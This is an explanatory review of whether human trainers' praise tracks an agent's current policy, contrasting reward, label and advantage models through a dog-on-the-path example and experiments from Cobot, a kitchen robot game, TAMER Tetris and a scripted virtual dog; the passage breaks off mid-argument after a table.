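# Does human feedback track what the agent currently does? The experimental evidence

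## Three models of what a trainer's praise means

People teach dogs, children and, more recently, machines through evaluative feedback, which is a reaction a person gives after an action to say how good it was. It can be praise, a scolding, a treat, a shock or a number on a scale. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes a labrador puppy, Fido, whose owner scolds him for ignoring the paved path to the house and trampling a freshly planted flowerbed. Suppose Fido has trampled the flowers every day for a month, but today he goes around them in a long, clumsy loop across the lawn and gets to the door late. The path would still have been better. Should the owner praise the detour?

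An owner who remembers Fido walking through the flowers yesterday may well praise him for today's loop off the path. If Fido had kept to the path for a month, the same owner might scold him for the same loop. An owner with a simple rule that the path is good and everything else is bad would object both times. Several experiments offer evidence about which of these owners real people resemble, many of them using an animated dog on a grid of tiles.

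### Policy, value and advantage

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from rewards. The agent, here the dog, acts, and the trainer is the person who reacts. At each moment the agent is in some situation, or state, s, and takes an action, a. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The rule may be random, so π(s,a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For example, "tramples the flowers nine times in ten" describes a policy. An episode is one run from the start position to the goal or to a time limit. In some of the experiments, an episode is called a game day.

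Two further quantities measure how well things are going. Both require that somebody can score the task, for example by adding points for reaching the door and subtracting them for crushed tulips or wasted time. These points are separate from the trainer's praise, and in most of the experiments they exist only in the trainer's head, as a sense of what the dog should achieve.

The action value Q(s,a) is the total score the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its usual policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the total it can expect if it just follows its usual policy from the start. V is therefore an average of the action values, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it:

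V(s) = Σ π(s,a) Q(s,a), summing over the actions a.

(Formal treatments usually let later points count for a little less than earlier ones. Nothing below depends on that.) The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the agent would on average from the same spot. That average, V, depends on the policy, so the advantage does too. The same detour across the lawn can have a different advantage in June than in May, because what Fido would otherwise have done may have changed.

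### Three predictions about recorded feedback

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) write three interpretations of feedback as equations for f(s,a), the feedback a trainer gives to action a in state s. They study whether an algorithm can learn from each kind of feedback, but the equations also predict what an experimenter should find in records of trainers' feedback.

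Under the **reward model**, f(s,a) = R(s,a), a fixed number for each action in each situation. Shah and colleagues take R to be the immediate payoff of a single step. Other work lets it also cover long-run consequences. One example is TAMER, a framework in which the agent learns to predict its trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. According to *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots, R in TAMER amounts to an action value under the best possible policy. The difference between these readings hardly matters for the records, because under either one an owner who gives half a biscuit for the detour in May gives the same for it in June.

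The reward model assumes only that the owner's rewards have fixed values, not that the owner wants Fido to collect as many biscuits as he can. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) explains why that second assumption would be a problem. If the owner gives a biscuit for every step along the path toward the house, a dog who maximizes biscuits will walk back and forth along the path forever and never go in.

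Under the **optimality-label model** (or label model), feedback is a judgment of whether an action is correct. In the version by Shah and colleagues, the feedback f(s,a) is 1 if a is the action the trainer wants in state s and 0 otherwise. Ho and colleagues (2015) model a trainer who rewards actions that match the desired one and punishes those that don't. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) also treat feedback as discrete communication rather than as a quantity, and add that its meaning depends on the trainer's strategy, since some people use silence as a signal. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a variant in which the trainer gives the correct label only with a certain probability. In this variant, a trainer may occasionally say "good dog" by mistake after a detour, but if the error rate is constant, the mistake should be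 no more common after a month of trampling than after a month of good walks.

The label model is a special case of the reward model in which the fixed feedback function has only two values. The general reward model also allows values in between, so a trainer can give faint praise to an action of middling quality. In both models, feedback does not depend on the agent's current policy.

In the **advantage model**, feedback equals the advantage, f(s,a) = A(s,a), or is at least proportional to it, so the signs and ratios matter but the units do not. This makes feedback policy-dependent, meaning that the response to the same action changes as the agent's habits change. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) proposed this model as a better account of what trainers do, and its conclusion has since entered the general literature. For instance,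 *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports policy-dependence as a finding of that study and extends the idea to any training signal that depends on the learner's current competence. Because later work relies on this claim about how people give praise, the experiments behind it deserve a close look.

### What professional trainers recommend

MacGlashan and colleagues did not start from the mathematics alone. Behavior analysts, they write, citing a 2011 work by Miltenberger, teach trainers three patterns of feedback, and all three are policy-dependent:

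- Diminishing returns: the trainer gradually praises a good action less as the agent adopts it.
- Differential feedback: the size of the response follows the size of the improvement or deterioration.
- Praise for suboptimal improvement: the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is a step up from the agent's habits, and responds negatively to the same action once the agent has moved past it.

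MacGlashan and colleagues call the last pattern "policy shaping". An unrelated algorithm that Griffith and colleagues published in 2013 has the same name but rests on the label model, so this report uses the longer description to avoid confusion.

The classic method for praising suboptimal improvement is B. F. Skinner's. In a 1951 article, which Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* quotes at length, Skinner explains how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. When the dog does this more and more often, the trainer moves to a slightly higher line and rewards only heads above that, so a height that earned meat a few minutes earlier now earns nothing. Skinner had probably never tried this on a dog when he wrote the article. *LOOK* magazine then challenged him to demonstrate it, and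 within twenty minutes he had a Dalmatian named Agnes running up a wall.

Standard advice for pet owners follows the diminishing-returns model. The American Kennel Club's *How to Fade the Lure* describes giving a food reward for every performance while the dog is learning a cue, then varying the rate of reward once the dog understands it. Animal Behavior College's *Randomly Rewarding Training Treats* recommends rewarding only the best attempts once the dog responds to the cue 90% of the time.

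Practical sources offer less support for differential feedback. In *Karen's Letters*, the animal trainer Karen Pryor uses "jackpot" to mean a surprisingly big reward that depends on what the animal has done, but she opens by asking whether jackpots are good, bad or nonexistent. Giving a big reward for one fine performance also differs from giving rewards in proportion to improvement.

The professionals and the advantage model broadly agree, though not in every detail. When a dog repeats an old height, Skinner withholds meat but does not scold it, whereas the advantage model calls for a negative response. Dog schools thin out their treats partly for a reason unrelated to measuring improvement. Animal Behavior College points to lottery players, who keep buying tickets against terrible odds because the prize is so large. When behavior deteriorates, Pryor's rule in *Don't Shoot the Dog* is to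 "Go back to kindergarten", a quick review of the earlier steps with easy rewards. None of this is evidence about untrained people. What owners do of their own accord can differ from what a manual tells them to do, and most of the experiments recruited ordinary members of the public.

### One corner, three choices

An earlier version of the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues contains a short argument, with three actions and no numbers, that advantage produces all three patterns. It is easier to follow with numbers. Put Fido at the corner where the path meets the garden. Trampling the flowers is worth 0 points, the detour across the lawn is worth 6 and the path is worth 10. Assume that he never comes back to the corner in the same episode and that he behaves equally well afterwards whichever way he goes. Then the three action values stay put while his habits at the corner change. (Without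 that assumption Q would shift along with the policy, and the arithmetic would get messier.)

Fido takes his habitual action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If his habit is trampling, then

V = 0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8,

and the advantage of the detour is 6 − 0.8 = +5.2. If the detour itself is the habit, V rises to 5.9, and if the path is the habit, V is 9.3. The full set of advantages looks like this:

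| Fido's habit | V | Trampling (worth 0) | Detour (worth 6) | Path (worth 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trampling | 0.8 | −0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| Detour | 5.9 | −5.9 | +0.1 | +4.1 |
| Path | 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |

The detour's column shows praise for suboptimal improvement. An owner who follows the advantage model praises the detour when Fido is a trampler (+5.2), barely reacts when it is what Fido always does (+0.1), and scolds him for it once he knows the path (−3.3). The path's column shows diminishing returns, falling from +9.2 to +4.1 to +0.7. The top row shows differential feedback, with the path getting almost twice as much praise as the detour because it is the bigger improvement.

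The decline for the best action follows from a rearrangement of the definition. Let p be the probability that the agent takes action a, and let M be the average value of its other actions, weighted by how often it takes them. Then

A(s,a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s,a) − M).

As an action becomes a habit, 1 − p shrinks toward zero, and so does the advantage. When the dog stays on the path 90% of the time, the advantage is 0.1 × (10 − 3) = 0.7. At 99%, with the remaining 1% split evenly among the other actions, it is 0.07. Once the dog never leaves the path, the model predicts zero feedback for staying on it and scolding for leaving it.

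The other two models need no such table because the owner's feedback doesn't depend on what Fido usually does. Under the reward model, the owner gives trampling, the detour and the path fixed values, such as 0, 6 and 10, or −5, +1 and +5 if he likes to scold. Under the label model, trampling and the detour are always "wrong" and the path is always "right".

In each row, the advantages average to zero when weighted by how often Fido takes each action. In the top row, for example, 0.90 × (−0.8) + 0.05 × 5.2 + 0.05 × 9.2 = 0. So a trainer who follows the advantage model exactly and responds to every action gives as much blame as praise in the long run, however well the dog behaves. A trainer whose feedback stays positive on balance over many sessions is not following the model exactly, even if the feedback rises and falls as the model predicts.

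### Telling the models apart

Praise for the detour on one afternoon fits the advantage model, but it fits the reward model equally well, since the detour may simply have a modest positive value. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter needs to see how trainers respond to the same action when the agent's usual behavior differs.

The most direct test varies the agent's history and holds its action fixed. One group of people trains an agent that has been doing badly, another group trains an agent that has been doing well, and then both agents take the same mediocre step. The reward and label models predict the same average response in both groups. With the numbers above, the advantage model predicts +5.2 in the first group and −3.3 in the second. It also predicts that a third group, whose agent has been taking the mediocre step all along, will give a response close to zero and between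 the other two. This third prediction matters because a change of sign between the first two groups would rule out the reward and label models without establishing the advantage model. Anyone who compares today's behavior with yesterday's, by any measure, will praise the improved agent more than the declining one.

The three models also differ on praise for an action the agent has mastered. Under the advantage model, praise for the path falls from 9.2 to 0.7 as the path goes from new to habitual, a drop of more than nine-tenths. Under the reward model the praise stays level, and under the label model the path is still "right". The size of the drop matters because praise that fell by a third and then held steady would fit none of the three models well.

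Fatigue could explain any decline in praise. MacGlashan and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss earlier reports of trainers giving less feedback over time. Suppose an owner judges actions by fixed values but loses 35% of his enthusiasm with each episode. His praise for the path would fall from 10 to about 0.75 in six episodes, which would look like evidence for the advantage model. Boredom would have the same effect, as would running out of treats or the effort of each word or click. Ho and colleagues leave such demands on the teacher out of their 2019 analysis, and note that a teacher may lose motivation after many steps with little progress. Feedback would then decline because the dog is failing, whereas diminishing returns require it to decline as the dog improves.

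A trainer may also praise less because further praise seems unnecessary, and this is harder to rule out than fatigue. Suppose an owner always means "right" when he praises, as in the label model, but stops once Fido plainly knows the path. His praise falls as the dog's competence rises, not merely as time passes, so controlling for elapsed time would not remove the effect. Ho and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in 2015. They favor the label model but concede that it does not fully account for shrinking rewards, and they suggest extending it to include the teacher's beliefs about what the learner has learned so far.

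Tiredness and economizing on feedback both pull responses toward zero, but neither can turn praise into blame. A change of sign is therefore stronger evidence than a decline of any size. In the dog-training tasks of both MacGlashan and colleagues and Ho and colleagues, the slider starts at "do nothing", so a trainer making little effort will leave it at or near zero. It also helps if every trainer watches the same number of episodes before the critical step, because tiredness should then be about equal across the groups, unless a well-behaved dog is duller to watch.

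A relapse is useful for the same reason. Suppose Fido keeps to the path for weeks and then tramples the tulips. Under the reward and label models, trampling gets the same response as always. A tired owner scolds him less than at the start. The advantage model predicts a much harsher scolding, −9.3 compared with −0.8 when trampling was his habit. If trampling becomes the habit again, praise for keeping to the path should rise from +0.7 back to +9.2, and a tired owner would have no reason to praise him more. Pryor's kindergarten rule resembles this second prediction, because the trainer gives easy rewards for ordinary good behavior after the dog's performance has slipped.

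The relapse case also shows that the advantage model, oddly, predicts weaker punishment the more often a dog misbehaves. A dog that tramples the flowers nine times in ten gets only −0.8 for doing it again, and a dog that always tramples them gets zero. Taken literally, the model implies that an owner would not punish a dog that always ruins the flowerbeds, but would punish a good dog severely for one lapse. It would be surprising if people behaved like that. Steady, severe punishment of a persistently bad agent would count against the advantage model, and experiments can test for it by including a learner that never improves.

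All these numbers are based on the assumption that the trainer knows the agent's policy, but trainers see only its actions. MacGlashan and colleagues observe that people would have to "peer inside" the learner to give feedback that matched the advantage exactly. In practice, they estimate the policy from what the learner does. People appear to be good at judging an agent's ability, as Ho and colleagues found, but an estimate from a few episodes is bound to be cautious, which weakens the predictions.

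Suppose the owner starts with a count of one for each of the three actions and adds one for every choice he observes. After two tramplings, he puts the probability of trampling at three-fifths and of each other action at one-fifth. His V is then 3.2, so his feedback for the detour is +2.8 instead of +5.2. After two walks along the path, his V is 7.2 and his feedback for the detour is −1.2 instead of −3.3. The sign still flips, but the gap between the two groups shrinks from 8.5 points to 4, and an experiment with few participants could miss it. When the dog masters an action, the owner's praise lags behind the improvement. His praise for the path starts at about 4.7, before he has seen anything, falls to 2.8 after two good walks, and is still 1.4 after seven. The advantage model therefore predicts some praise for a dog that has just become perfect if the trainer is not yet convinced. Leftover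 praise counts against the model only to the extent that it outlasts any reasonable doubt about the dog.

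## Early observations in a chat room, a robot lab and a Tetris game

Researchers first noticed that feedback might depend on the learner's progress while building agents that learn from human rewards. They mostly counted how often trainers reacted, rather than comparing how a trainer reacted to the same action before and after the agent's habits changed, so these early results bear on the three models only indirectly.

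### Rewards that dried up

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO. LambdaMOO is a text-based online world laid out as a mansion, where users chat in the rooms and act by typing verbs. Cobot already answered questions in the mansion's Living Room when its builders let it act unprompted in May 2000. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, including staying silent, raising a topic, commenting on the mood of the room, introducing two users to each other, and starting a "roll call". In this local word game, one user announces, for example, that they are tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who agrees joins in. Any user could type a verb to reward or punish Cobot, and playful verbs such as "hug" and "spank" also counted, but with less weight. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and blended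 the policies of whoever was present.

Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one event for every twenty actions. Most users (218) gave 20 events or fewer, and only 15 gave 50 or more. One user, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave 594, almost a fifth of the total.

The average reward per action fell, though it should have risen if the training was working. The total amount of feedback, praise and punishment combined, fell too. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that users' tastes changed, since LambdaMOO users prize novelty and a feature that delights them in its first week can irritate them later. The other is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding its correct actions or to punish an occasional mistake.

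For the second explanation, they point to User M and User S, the latter of whom gave feedback 69 times. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. User S liked social commentary, which Cobot's policy for S chose 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice. When either user was in the room, Cobot's behavior shifted toward that user's preferences, yet both gave feedback less and less often.

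User M's record fits poorly with a reward model in which the trainer never tires. If every roll call were worth a fixed amount to M, more roll calls should have brought more reward. Either M reacted to a smaller share of them, or M was present for fewer of them. The drop in punishment is much less informative, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes is punished less under any of the three models. Testing whether M became more lenient would require dividing punishments by the number of mistakes, but Isbell and colleagues divide by the number of actions. This matters because their remark about users ignoring the occasional mistake, if it holds, is evidence against the advantage model, which predicts an especially harsh response when a well-behaved agent makes a mistake.

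The satisfied-user explanation, that people stopped giving feedback because Cobot had learned what they wanted, also can't apply to most of the 254 people. For the vast majority, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random because they had given too little feedback for it to detect any strong preference.

The curves are also hard to interpret because they show a running average, the total reward so far divided by the number of actions so far. A running average keeps falling long after the underlying rate has levelled off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users react to 10% of Cobot's first 3,000 actions, while it is a novelty, and to 4% of its actions after that. The running average is then 5.8% after 10,000 actions, 4.6% after 30,000 and 4.3% after 60,000. It falls throughout, although the users have not changed since the first couple of weeks. The curves therefore fit a gradual decline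 that tracks Cobot's learning and a brief burst of curiosity equally well.

Cobot's job adds a complication that dog training lacks, because Cobot was there to entertain and jokes go stale. User O seemed to dislike roll calls particularly when there had already been several or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. O's feedback on a roll call therefore depended on what Cobot had done recently, but O may not have been comparing Cobot's skill with its past skill, since the tenth roll call of an evening is worse than the first. A reward model can account for this if the "situation" includes recent events in the room.

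In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) cited the decline in feedback to Cobot when they predicted that feedback would also fall over a training session. They had 18 people teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen by using the mouse to send feedback messages on a scale from −1 to +1. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many players were sending about one message per action or more. The average over the whole session was 0.77.

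Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in what players believed about the learner. Players could see Sophie's progress only in jumps, after a failure sent her back to the start. In interviews, they said that at some point they realized their messages were helping, and then sent more.

A second trend in the same sessions supports this reading. Players could attach a message to a particular object, such as the bowl, but the learning algorithm treated these messages like any others. Many players tried them early on, decided that they "did not seem to be working" and stopped. Tiredness should have reduced both kinds of message, but the same players sent more of the kind that appeared to work and dropped the kind that didn't.

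The kitchen game shows that a trainer's rate of feedback can rise while the learner improves, which Cobot's curves alone would not suggest. This doesn't refute diminishing returns, because the rising trend covers the first three quarters, and praise for routine success should fade mainly at the end. Many of the messages were also not evaluations, since players often used them to point Sophie toward what she should do next.

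Players in the kitchen game also praised more than they criticized. On average, 69.8% of a player's messages were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first attributed this to Sophie's improvement, but most players were already sending more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, well before she behaved correctly. A trainer who held her to a fixed standard of correctness would probably have found more to criticize than to praise at that stage. The advantage model allows early praise, because any sensible move beats a poor learner's average, but it also requires praise and blame to balance overall. Message counts can't show whether they did, since a few harsh messages could offset many mild ones.

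### When the learner does badly

In 2009, *How people talk when teaching a robot*, by Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, examined what people said to a robotic dinosaur while it selected toy buildings to knock down. In these one-on-one, unscripted sessions, people used intensely emotional vocalizations unprompted, didn't wait for the robot to finish an action before speaking, and varied their vocal input with the robot's performance history.

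The last finding, a dependence on history, would contradict the reward and label models if what people said was a judgment of the action. But someone who speaks before the building has fallen may be warning or coaxing the robot. Even a teacher who judges each finished action by a fixed standard has reason to warn a pupil sooner when it has just failed twice. Emotion also carries over, so annoyance at one mistake can affect the voice during the next attempt.

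The general finding of Kim and colleagues, that trainers vary their speech with the learner's history, is compatible with opposite patterns. A trainer who follows the advantage model grows milder toward a learner that keeps failing, whereas an exasperated trainer grows harsher.

An experimenter can learn more by controlling how badly the learner behaves. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) did this in *How humans teach agents*, where students trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris. Each of the agent's actions placed one falling piece. The trainer pressed one key for praise or another for criticism, up to four times for emphasis, and the agent learned to predict this feedback.

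Knox and colleagues randomly assigned the students to three groups. In the first, of 19 trainers, the agent always chose the placement for which it predicted the best feedback. In the second, a "reactive" group of 30, the agent chose among five placements ranging from its predicted best to its predicted worst. The less feedback it had recently received, the worse the placements it tended to choose. The third group, also of 30, controlled for the timing of the bad play. Each of these "yoked" trainers was paired with a reactive trainer, and the yoked trainer's agent played badly whenever that partner had given little feedback, so its lapses did not depend on its own trainer's attention.

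The reactive agents were very sensitive to gaps in feedback. Knox and colleagues measured recent feedback with a weighted average in which each move counts a fifth as much as the one after it. If a trainer has responded to every move, the measure is 1. It drops to 0.2 after one move without feedback and to 0.04 after two, so a student who let one placement pass without comment was likely to see a poor one next.

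Knox and colleagues expected misbehavior to draw more feedback, but across the full sample, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. The agents that always played their best ended up better at Tetris than the others.

The increase appears only when the analysis is limited to trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game and leaves out the first 160 moves. Knox and colleagues applied these limits because they reasoned that deliberately bad moves look like misbehavior only if the agent can otherwise play well. Among these trainers, the reactive group gave more feedback than the group with well-behaved agents, a marginally significant difference (p < 0.1), and also gave more than the yoked group.

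That reasoning is sensible, but the filter weakens the comparison. It kept 16 of the 19 trainers with well-behaved agents and only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because excluding a failing trainer also meant excluding their partner. Teaching Tetris to an agent that keeps sabotaging itself may take an unusually attentive person. If so, the remaining reactive trainers might have given more feedback than average regardless of what their agents did.

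Knox and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as the first causal link between misbehavior and a teacher's attention, and later work repeats the result without the qualification. A 2013 paper that shares an author with the Tetris study reports that the misbehaving agents received more feedback but performed worse, which combines a feedback result from the filtered sample with a performance result from the full one.

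Even a solid increase would not show which model is right. An owner with fixed values might shout whenever Fido tramples the tulips and barely react when he walks along the path. He would then react more often in weeks when Fido tramples more, even though his values hadn't changed. Similarly, a Tetris trainer who always criticizes an ugly placement but only sometimes praises a decent one will give feedback more often when the agent plays badly, without ever comparing today's play with yesterday's.

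If the gap between the reactive and yoked groups is real, it points to another process. Both groups saw bad play, but it followed the trainer's own silence only in the reactive group. Knox and colleagues suggest that the bad play may in effect have punished trainers for inattention. That would concern how people learn to keep giving feedback and have little to do with the standard by which they judge a move.

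### Roles, instructions and displays

Trainers may also give less feedback because the agent no longer seems to need teaching. An earlier experiment in the same Tetris study tested a similar idea. Knox and colleagues told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. Some of the researchers expected the first group to cut back sharply once the agent was playing reasonably well, which would not be a reason for the critics to stop.

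The two groups gave feedback equally often, and this did not change over the nine blocks of 80 moves that Knox and colleagues compared. A Bayesian analysis put the odds at more than four to one in favor of no difference, both in how often people gave feedback and in how well the agents learned to play. So people who thought they were teaching showed no sign of letting their feedback drop off sooner.

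The instructions may have left little room for an effect to show, however. They told students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which covers almost every move, and both groups responded at a high rate. For the misbehavior experiment, the researchers therefore told students to press a key if they felt it was "necessary" to reward or punish the agent. The group with well-behaved agents then gave less feedback than the teachers in the earlier experiment, whose agents worked in the same way. This comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that changing a single word can affect whether people comment on competent play. An experimenter who asks for feedback when it is needed encourages trainers to stop giving it once the agent plays well, and may then record the drop as diminishing returns.

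What trainers see on the screen matters at least as much. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) reports on 51 volunteers who trained Tetris agents over the internet for as long as they liked within a week. Sixteen of them saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game so far. The remaining 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the current board looked unlike any board on which the trainer had given feedback. The agents learned the same way in all three groups and did not use the charts.

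Both charts increased the total amount of feedback compared with the plain game, by 165% for the performance chart and by 390% for the uncertainty chart. But people with a chart also trained for longer, and totals are misleading unless one allows for that. Trainers with the performance chart sat through 565% more moves than those without, and trainers with the uncertainty chart through 274% more (the second difference fell short of significance). Dividing one by the other gives a rough rate per move:

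| Group | Feedback, relative to plain game | Moves, relative to plain game | Feedback per move, relative to plain game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance chart | 2.65 | 6.65 | 0.40 |
| Uncertainty chart | 4.90 | 3.74 | 1.31 |

People who could follow the agent's progress gave far more feedback in total, but less than half as much per move. This could reflect diminishing returns, since the agents that got the least feedback per move also finished as the best players, clearing about 1,242 lines a game compared with 927 for the plain game and 645 for the uncertainty chart. But the differences in performance are not significant, and the group with the performance chart also trained for longest. Feedback tailed off over time in this study, so a group that trains for more moves will have a lower average rate even if its trainers are only getting tired.

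The uncertainty chart shows how easily the rate of feedback can stop reflecting the quality of the agent's play. It gave trainers a reason to press keys that was unrelated to whether the agent was improving, getting worse or playing correctly. Pressing either key on an unfamiliar board lowered the bar, whether or not the judgment was good. Li and colleagues think that trainers began trying to shrink the bar, and cite the management adage "you get what you measure". In the later stages, these trainers were still giving feedback on a wide range of boards, including many with a hump in the middle that were probably of little use for learning.

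### What tiredness could and could not produce

Tiredness alone could explain the decline in feedback to Cobot, since User M had reacted to nearly 600 actions by the end. It could also explain the decline in the internet Tetris study and the low rate of feedback per move among the trainers who stayed longest. In each case, time passed as the agent improved, so the feedback counts can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of the agent's improvement. Some of the decline in the Tetris study may come from trainers leaving rather than giving feedback less often, since departures also lower the feedback per block of moves. Everyone who saw the plain game had stopped by the fifteenth block of 200 moves.

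Fatigue doesn't explain two of the results. In the kitchen game, people sent more messages per action as the session went on. In Tetris, trainers with the uncertainty chart reacted more often per move, over nearly four times as many moves. So fatigue is not always the main influence on how much feedback people give. Neither result favors the advantage model, however, since feedback in the kitchen game rose as Sophie was improving, and the chart prompted the extra feedback in Tetris.

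If trainers give more feedback after an agent gets worse, tiredness is probably not the cause, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group started out fresher than another. Boredom is harder to rule out. A Tetris agent that places every piece sensibly is dull to watch, and an absurd placement may regain the attention of a trainer whose standards have not changed. A trainer with fixed values who mainly reacts to bad moves would also give more feedback when the agent gets worse.

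When an agent gets worse, the trainer sees both worse moves and a decline, so we can't tell from a count of key presses how much the trainer is responding to each. MacGlashan and colleagues later separated the two by showing trainers different histories that all led up to the same step.

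## The same step praised or punished, depending on what came before

MacGlashan and colleagues scripted a virtual dog's behavior to test whether its earlier actions change how people react to its current ones. They recruited trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to teach the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without going through any green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider whose labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing" in the middle, to praise and treats. MacGlashan and colleagues coded each setting as a number from −50 to +50.

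The dog could take three routes:

- The "bad" route went straight through the green tiles to the goal.
- The "alright" route went left, then up, then on to the goal. It avoided the green tiles but was longer than it needed to be.
- The "good" route was the shortest one that avoided the green tiles.

In Fido's garden, these would be trampling the flowers, the detour and the path.

Each trainer watched three episodes, all starting from the same tile, and the trainer's slider had no effect on the dog. In the first two episodes, the improving group saw the dog take the bad route, the steady group saw the alright route, and the degrading group saw the good route. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The key measurement is the slider setting after the first step of the third episode, when all the trainers had just seen the same move from the same tile and only the history differed. Later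 steps are harder to compare because by then the improving and degrading groups had already seen the dog's behavior change.

The reward and label models predict the same average response in all three groups, whereas the advantage model predicts praise for the improving dog, almost nothing for the steady dog and punishment for the degrading dog. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues expect only that the improving group will give more positive feedback than the other two.

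### What the trainers did

| Group | First two episodes | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

On average, people praised a step to the left if the dog had behaved badly before, and punished it otherwise. Feedback in the improving group differed from feedback in each of the other two groups (both p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons), while the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly from each other.

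The differences are large. The means of the improving and steady groups are 28.1 points apart, and the typical spread within those groups is 23.4 points, so the standardized difference is about 1.2. Between the improving and degrading groups, it is about 1.0. If the responses were roughly bell-shaped, a random trainer from the improving group would score the step higher than a random trainer from the steady group about 80% of the time, and higher than one from the degrading group about 75% of the time.

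The evidence that trainers praised the improved dog is weaker. A one-sided test counts only departures in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. For Z = 1.71, the one-sided p-value is about 0.04 and the two-sided one about 0.09, so the result would not have been significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. MacGlashan and colleagues had planned the one-sided test, and the theory predicts praise, so the choice is defensible. Still, we should be less confident that history turns punishment into praise than that it affects feedback at all, a claim that rests on the comparisons between groups.

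The improving group's mean of +9.8 is a poor summary of how its trainers responded. The median was +24, so half of them gave the step +24 or more, and the other half must have averaged −4.4 or lower. Many trainers praised the improved dog generously, while some others punished it, perhaps because they had held it to the standard of the good route all along.

Neither version of the paper gives the number of participants, but the reported statistics allow a rough estimate. For a given mean and spread, Z grows with the square root of the number of people, and the three reported values would fit groups of about 15 to 30 if the responses were bell-shaped. Responses in the improving group were skewed, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Even so, it shows that the experiment could have missed a fair-sized difference between the steady and degrading groups. With 20 trainers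 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from 7 points harsher treatment of the degrading dog to 22 points milder.

### What a fixed standard cannot explain

Trainers who all gave the step left a fixed value or label could not have produced the difference between the groups. The reward model could still fit this result if the dog's past counted as part of its current situation, but then a "fixed" value could change with every episode and the model would hardly predict anything.

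Tiredness is not a plausible explanation either. Everyone had watched only two short episodes before the crucial step, and the two groups with negative averages had to move the slider far from "Do Nothing" to produce those averages.

### Punished for staying the same

The steady group's feedback is a problem for the advantage model. Their dog did exactly what it had done twice before, so the model predicts a response of about zero. The trainers gave −18.3 on average, more than a third of the way to the harshest punishment on the slider. Uncertainty about the dog's habits doesn't explain much of this gap. With the numbers from Fido's garden, the model predicts that a cautious owner who has seen only two detours would give the next one +0.4.

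The degrading group, whose dog had got worse, was 7.5 points milder than the steady group. That difference may well be chance, but it isn't evidence of a special penalty for regression, which would have made the degrading group the harshest.

The size of the trainers' responses is also hard to explain. In a computer simulation on a larger map of the same kind, MacGlashan and colleagues score +5 for reaching the goal and −1 for each green tile. A dog that walks through six green tiles there ends up with −1, and a dog that avoids them gets +5. If each step of delay takes 1% off the prize, a safe route that is two steps longer scores about 4.9. By that scoring, going from bad to alright gains nearly 6 points, and going from good to alright loses about 0.1. The trainers' average response was +9.8 to the first change and −10.8 to the second.

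The instructions asked for a fast dog, so the trainers probably minded the extra steps more than the simulation does. But the two changes would deserve equal and opposite responses only if the longer route were halfway between the good route and walking through the green in how bad it was. Some trainers may have felt that way. The experiment includes only one size of improvement and one size of deterioration, and nobody asked the trainers how much each mattered, so it can't show that the size of the feedback follows the size of the change.

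A defender of the advantage model could reply that trainers expect progress. After giving feedback for two episodes, they had reason to think the dog would learn from it. On this view, the right baseline is what the dog should be doing by now, and a dog that repeats its old detour falls short of that baseline.

The reply has some force, and the garden numbers show how far it goes. Trampling is worth 0, the detour 6 and the path 10. Suppose the owner thinks that after two episodes of feedback there is an even chance that Fido will repeat his habit and an even chance that he will take the path:

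| Fido's habit | What the owner expects | Response to the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Trampling | 5 | +1 |
| Detour | 8 | −2 |
| Path | 10 | −4 |

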